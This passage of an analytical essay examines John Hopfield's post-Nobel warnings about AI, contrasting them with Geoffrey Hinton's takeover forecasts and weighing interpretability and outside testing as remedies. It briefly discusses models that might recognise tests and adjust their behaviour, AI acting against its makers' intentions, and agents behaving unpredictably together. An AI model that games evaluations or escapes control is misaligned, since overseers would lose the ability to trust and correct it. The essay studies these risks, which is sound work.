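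The Lamarr Institute's *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) disagrees, and argues that a Nobel Prize for AI research is "more than justifiable" because AI's applications are transforming daily life. This partly concedes the objection, since it justifies the award by AI's success. That success very probably affected the timing of the prize, 42 years after Hopfield's paper, but it does not explain why physicists took up his model in the 1980s, when neural networks had few uses, or why he received the Dirac Medal, a prize for theoretical physics, in 2001.

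The objection is stronger against the Academy's description of the two methods as "the foundation of today's powerful machine learning". Schmidhuber replies that neither plays any part in the applications the committee lists, and Bialek, who welcomed the prize, largely agrees about language models. Hopfield and Hinton changed how researchers thought about neural networks, but current systems do not run on either method.

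### The laureates' authority on AI risk

Both men used the attention to warn about AI. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* reported Hinton's fear that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. Such warnings could be right or wrong regardless of whether the 1982 network counts as physics or Amari deserved a share of the prize. Even if credit for the early work did confer authority, giving Amari some of that credit would change little, because his comment on the prize also said that people should be concerned about AI's effects on society and civilisation.

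Hopfield's work qualifies him to speak about one part of the problem. He knows from experience what it takes to explain a large network whose abilities belong to no single unit, and that understanding the units is far from enough, so he can recognise when such an explanation is missing. His prize is not evidence that he knows how a particular language model behaves, how well its developers can control it, or how likely a disaster is. Those questions call for experiments on current systems and some knowledge of the companies and governments involved. He has a little relevant policy experience, having worked with other scientists on ethical limits for gene editing, according to Princeton University. Hinton has a stronger claim to expertise, but it comes more from his decades of work on deep learning than from the Boltzmann machine.

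Winning a prize for work on AI gives a scientist only limited authority on its dangers, as a later award shows. In 2025 the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering went to seven people for modern machine learning: Hopfield, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li (who led the creation of a huge set of labelled images), and Bill Dally and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The work was clearly engineering, and the judges credited data and hardware as well as algorithms. But the winners disagree about the danger. Hopfield and Bengio had signed the pause letter, while LeCun had publicly rejected it.

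## What Hopfield said about AI from October 2024 on, and whether his argument holds

Hopfield spoke about AI at some length at a press conference in Princeton on the day of the prize. He answered questions that journalists had sent in beforehand. He returned to the subject a few times over the next nine months, usually briefly.

### The press conference

Hopfield began with two hazardous technologies whose rise he had watched, biological engineering and nuclear physics, according to the agency report in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024). He said people are used to technologies that have "capabilities in both directions", good and bad.

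Hopfield also said of AI, "As a physicist, I'm very unnerved by something which has no control," and said he did not understand the technology well enough to know how far someone could push it. He called modern AI systems "absolute marvels" but found it "very, very unnerving" that people know so little about how they function.

He traced this ignorance to size and complexity. According to Town Topics, he said of a sufficiently large and complex system, "You have to say the system contains some new physics". Its collective properties may change once all the interactions are present, he argued, so nobody can tell whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works".

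His example was ice-nine, a crystal that a scientist in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle* devises to help soldiers cope with mud. Its water molecules lock together in a form that stays solid at room temperature, and any liquid water that touches it freezes into the same form. When some of it gets into the sea, the world's oceans freeze and civilisation collapses. The example suits Hopfield's point because ice-nine is made of ordinary water molecules, and someone could know a great deal about a single molecule without knowing that many of them could do this.

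Hopfield therefore said he would "strongly advocate understanding as an essential need of the field", and thought Hinton would too. He expected AI to develop abilities that nobody can yet imagine. He also wondered about living beside something bigger and faster than people. Caltech quotes him as saying, "Now, can you peacefully inhabit with me? I don't know."

Princeton University reported that Hopfield also compared AI's present position to that of gene editing some decades earlier, when he and other scientists helped to set "ethical guardrails" for it. The university names neither a committee nor a year. His timing fits the 1970s debates over recombinant DNA better than gene editing in today's sense, which became common only after 2012. The comparison was the closest he came that day to proposing something other than research, and none of these accounts includes what he thought the guardrails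 for AI should be.

### Later remarks

In his telephone interview for the Nobel Prize website, Hopfield said of Hinton, "I share his worries." *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Skuse, 2024) quotes the rest of his answer. Hopfield said people always worry when things look very powerful and they don't understand why. They then cannot tell what the things might do, how to control them, or even "if control is an issue". This is more tentative than "something which has no control", because it leaves open whether control is a problem at all.

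Later that October he spoke to his old college's student newspaper, The Swarthmore Phoenix, for *Nobel Laureate John Hopfield ’54 H’92 on Role of Liberal Arts Foundation* (2024). He recalled steering away from "the physics of the small" as a student in the early 1950s because it led towards nuclear weapons. He said these weapons are still a real issue, but no longer because people don't understand the physics: "It's much more of a political issue". The remark bears directly on his argument about AI, though he was not talking about AI when he made it. He also said machine learning was too new and too narrow to be a good undergraduate major.

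The slides of Hopfield's Nobel lecture in December contain nothing about the dangers of AI. They end with the question of how mind emerges from brain, which he calls "the deepest question posed by our humanity". In July 2025 he discussed the future of AI and his "greatest fears" about it on a podcast recorded at his cottage in England, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *John Hopfield*, which does not specify the fears.

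Hopfield's emphasis changed little in his October 2024 remarks. He talked about what people do not know. He did not predict a disaster, give a probability or set a date.

### How Hinton's warning differs

Hinton does give probabilities and dates. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he gives AI a 50 percent chance of becoming smarter than people within roughly four to 19 years. He argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knows is a baby controlling its mother, and there the difference in intelligence is small and the baby's control took a lot of evolution to produce. He considers it crazy to say either that everything will be fine or that AI will inevitably take over.

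In the telephone interview in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton also said that governments should force the big companies to spend much more on safety research. At his own press conference, he asked that governments make companies supply the computing power for it. He opposes publishing the weights of large models because people can then retrain the models for harmful purposes. Like Hopfield, he looks to biologists for a precedent. When the interviewer brought up their Asilomar meetings, Hinton called the meetings a good model, but he expected agreement on AI to be much harder because AI has so many more practical uses than cloning.

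*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and responded to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions.

Hopfield's argument, unlike Hinton's, does not depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. Ice-nine has no intelligence or aims. A system less capable than a person could still have a hidden fault, and could do great damage if enough people relied on it. Hopfield's worry therefore applies to systems already in use, and would still apply if Hinton's forecast turned out to be wrong. But it is also much vaguer. Hopfield does not say what the fault might be or how likely it is, and he recommends little beyond research.

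### The argument from emergence

Hopfield did not set out a formal argument on these occasions, but his remarks fit together like this:

1. A large system of interacting parts can have properties that nobody can read off the parts.
2. A modern AI system is a system of this kind.
3. Its makers therefore cannot rule out that it has an unwanted property.
4. Nobody therefore knows its limits or how to control it.

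Few physicists would dispute Hopfield's starting point. *Emergence of brains* (2025), an article in PRX Life, lists the emergence of behaviours that are "more than the sum of their parts" among the major themes of theoretical physics.

The spurious states of Hopfield's own 1982 network (the false memories that arise when stored patterns interact) illustrate the point on a small scale, though he did not use the network as an example. When the eight-unit network stores any two of the patterns a, b and c, its only stable states are those two patterns and their mirror images, but storing all three produces eight false memories. Someone who tested every pair would therefore find no false memories, and would be wrong to expect none with all three.

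The example also shows that a property can be emergent and still be predictable. Nobody can see the false memories by looking at the patterns one at a time, but the network has only 256 states, so a computer can check them all in an instant. A network of 100 units has about 10^30 states, too many to check, but physicists have a theory of the whole network that predicts when recall will fail. The argument therefore holds only if the makers of AI also lack an adequate analysis of the whole system.

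Language models look like systems of this kind. Hopfield chose the rule that set his network's weights, and he knew which patterns he had stored. A language model's developers choose the training procedure and the data, but the procedure then sets billions of weights, and as Hinton puts it, nobody programmed the resulting structure.

The weakest step in Hopfield's argument is from not knowing what faults a system has to not knowing whether people can control it. People control many things without having ruled out every fault in them. A driver with good brakes does not need to fully understand the engine, though the brakes must work whatever the engine does.

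### Is understanding enough, and is it necessary?

Hopfield's comparison with nuclear physics raises an objection to his emphasis on understanding. Physicists understood nuclear weapons well enough to build them, and the weapons are dangerous because of what governments might do with them. If researchers understood AI just as well, a company or a state could still misuse it, and the knowledge might help them build something more powerful. Hopfield's remark to The Swarthmore Phoenix that understanding is an essential need suggests he would accept this, since something can be essential without being enough. The objection doesn't refute his argument, but it weakens the case for research as the main remedy.

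It is harder to show that understanding is necessary at all. Doctors relied on trials and experience to use aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Aspirin did have a hidden, unwanted property. Around 1980, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Doctors stopped giving it to most children, and the illness nearly disappeared. Trial and error worked because each mistake hurt a limited number of people and left time to correct it.

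The obvious reply is ice-nine, because no one could recover from a first mistake with it. But Vonnegut invented ice-nine, and Hopfield gave no evidence that AI is more like it than like aspirin. The danger depends largely on how far a fault can spread before someone stops it. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so one fault could affect millions of users at once. Unlike a frozen ocean, a model that runs only on its developer's servers can be withdrawn. Once the developer has published the weights, withdrawal is no longer possible, which is a reason for caution about publishing them, separate from Hinton's worry about misuse.

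Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticised the pause letter, is sceptical of catastrophic risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They regard a catastrophe caused by an AI that pursues the wrong goals as the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. Their argument directly challenges Hopfield's because none of these safeguards requires anyone to explain what happens inside the network. It depends on the safeguards working, and on people having time to improve them when they fail.

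Hinton suggests another way to do without a full explanation. He says getting AI to behave reasonably is much like bringing up a child. Parents do not understand their child's brain, but they can reward good behaviour and, above all, demonstrate it. He complains that the big chatbots learn from everything their developers can collect, including the diaries of serial killers. Better examples would probably help, but developers have less reason than parents to be confident about how a lesson will carry over to a new situation, because a child shares its parents' biology and much of their way of life.

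### What researchers can explain

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, could in principle supply the analysis that Hopfield wants, and it has made real progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The stand-in is made up of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

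In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line, though nobody had programmed it to plan ahead. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that the inside of a language model is impossible to understand.

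But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also did not explain why the model's attention steps draw on some earlier words and not others. Even a complete explanation would cover only one answer, and to rule out an unwanted property, developers would need to know something about every answer the model could give. The energy proof does this for one property of the Hopfield network by showing that the network will settle from any starting state, but nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will behave safely.

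### What outside tests can establish

If developers cannot explain a model, perhaps outsiders can test it thoroughly enough to compensate. Hinton sees one advantage over testing people, which is that researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, for example, whereas people may change their behaviour if they realise someone is measuring them. He compares this change in behaviour to that of Volkswagen's cars, which ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The advantage disappears if a model can also recognise a test and adjust to it.

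In October 2026, the evaluation group METR examined how much such evidence can support when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models still had limited abilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

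Hopfield's central point therefore holds, because tests can give people reason to think that an unwanted property is rare but cannot rule it out. The stronger claim, that nobody knows a system's limits, is harder to defend. If a model keeps failing at the tasks a serious attack would require, even when testers help it, outsiders have good reason to think it could not carry out the attack, and they don't need a theory of its network to conclude this. But that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, unless safeguards or understanding improve too.

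Interaction between systems is even harder to test. Suppose a company tests hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) one at a time, then runs them where they can exchange messages. Together they might behave in ways that none of the tests revealed, which is close to what Hopfield described. Isolating the agents would prevent this, and it is the kind of restriction on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But it would protect people only while the isolation held, and the company would lose whatever the agents could achieve by cooperating.
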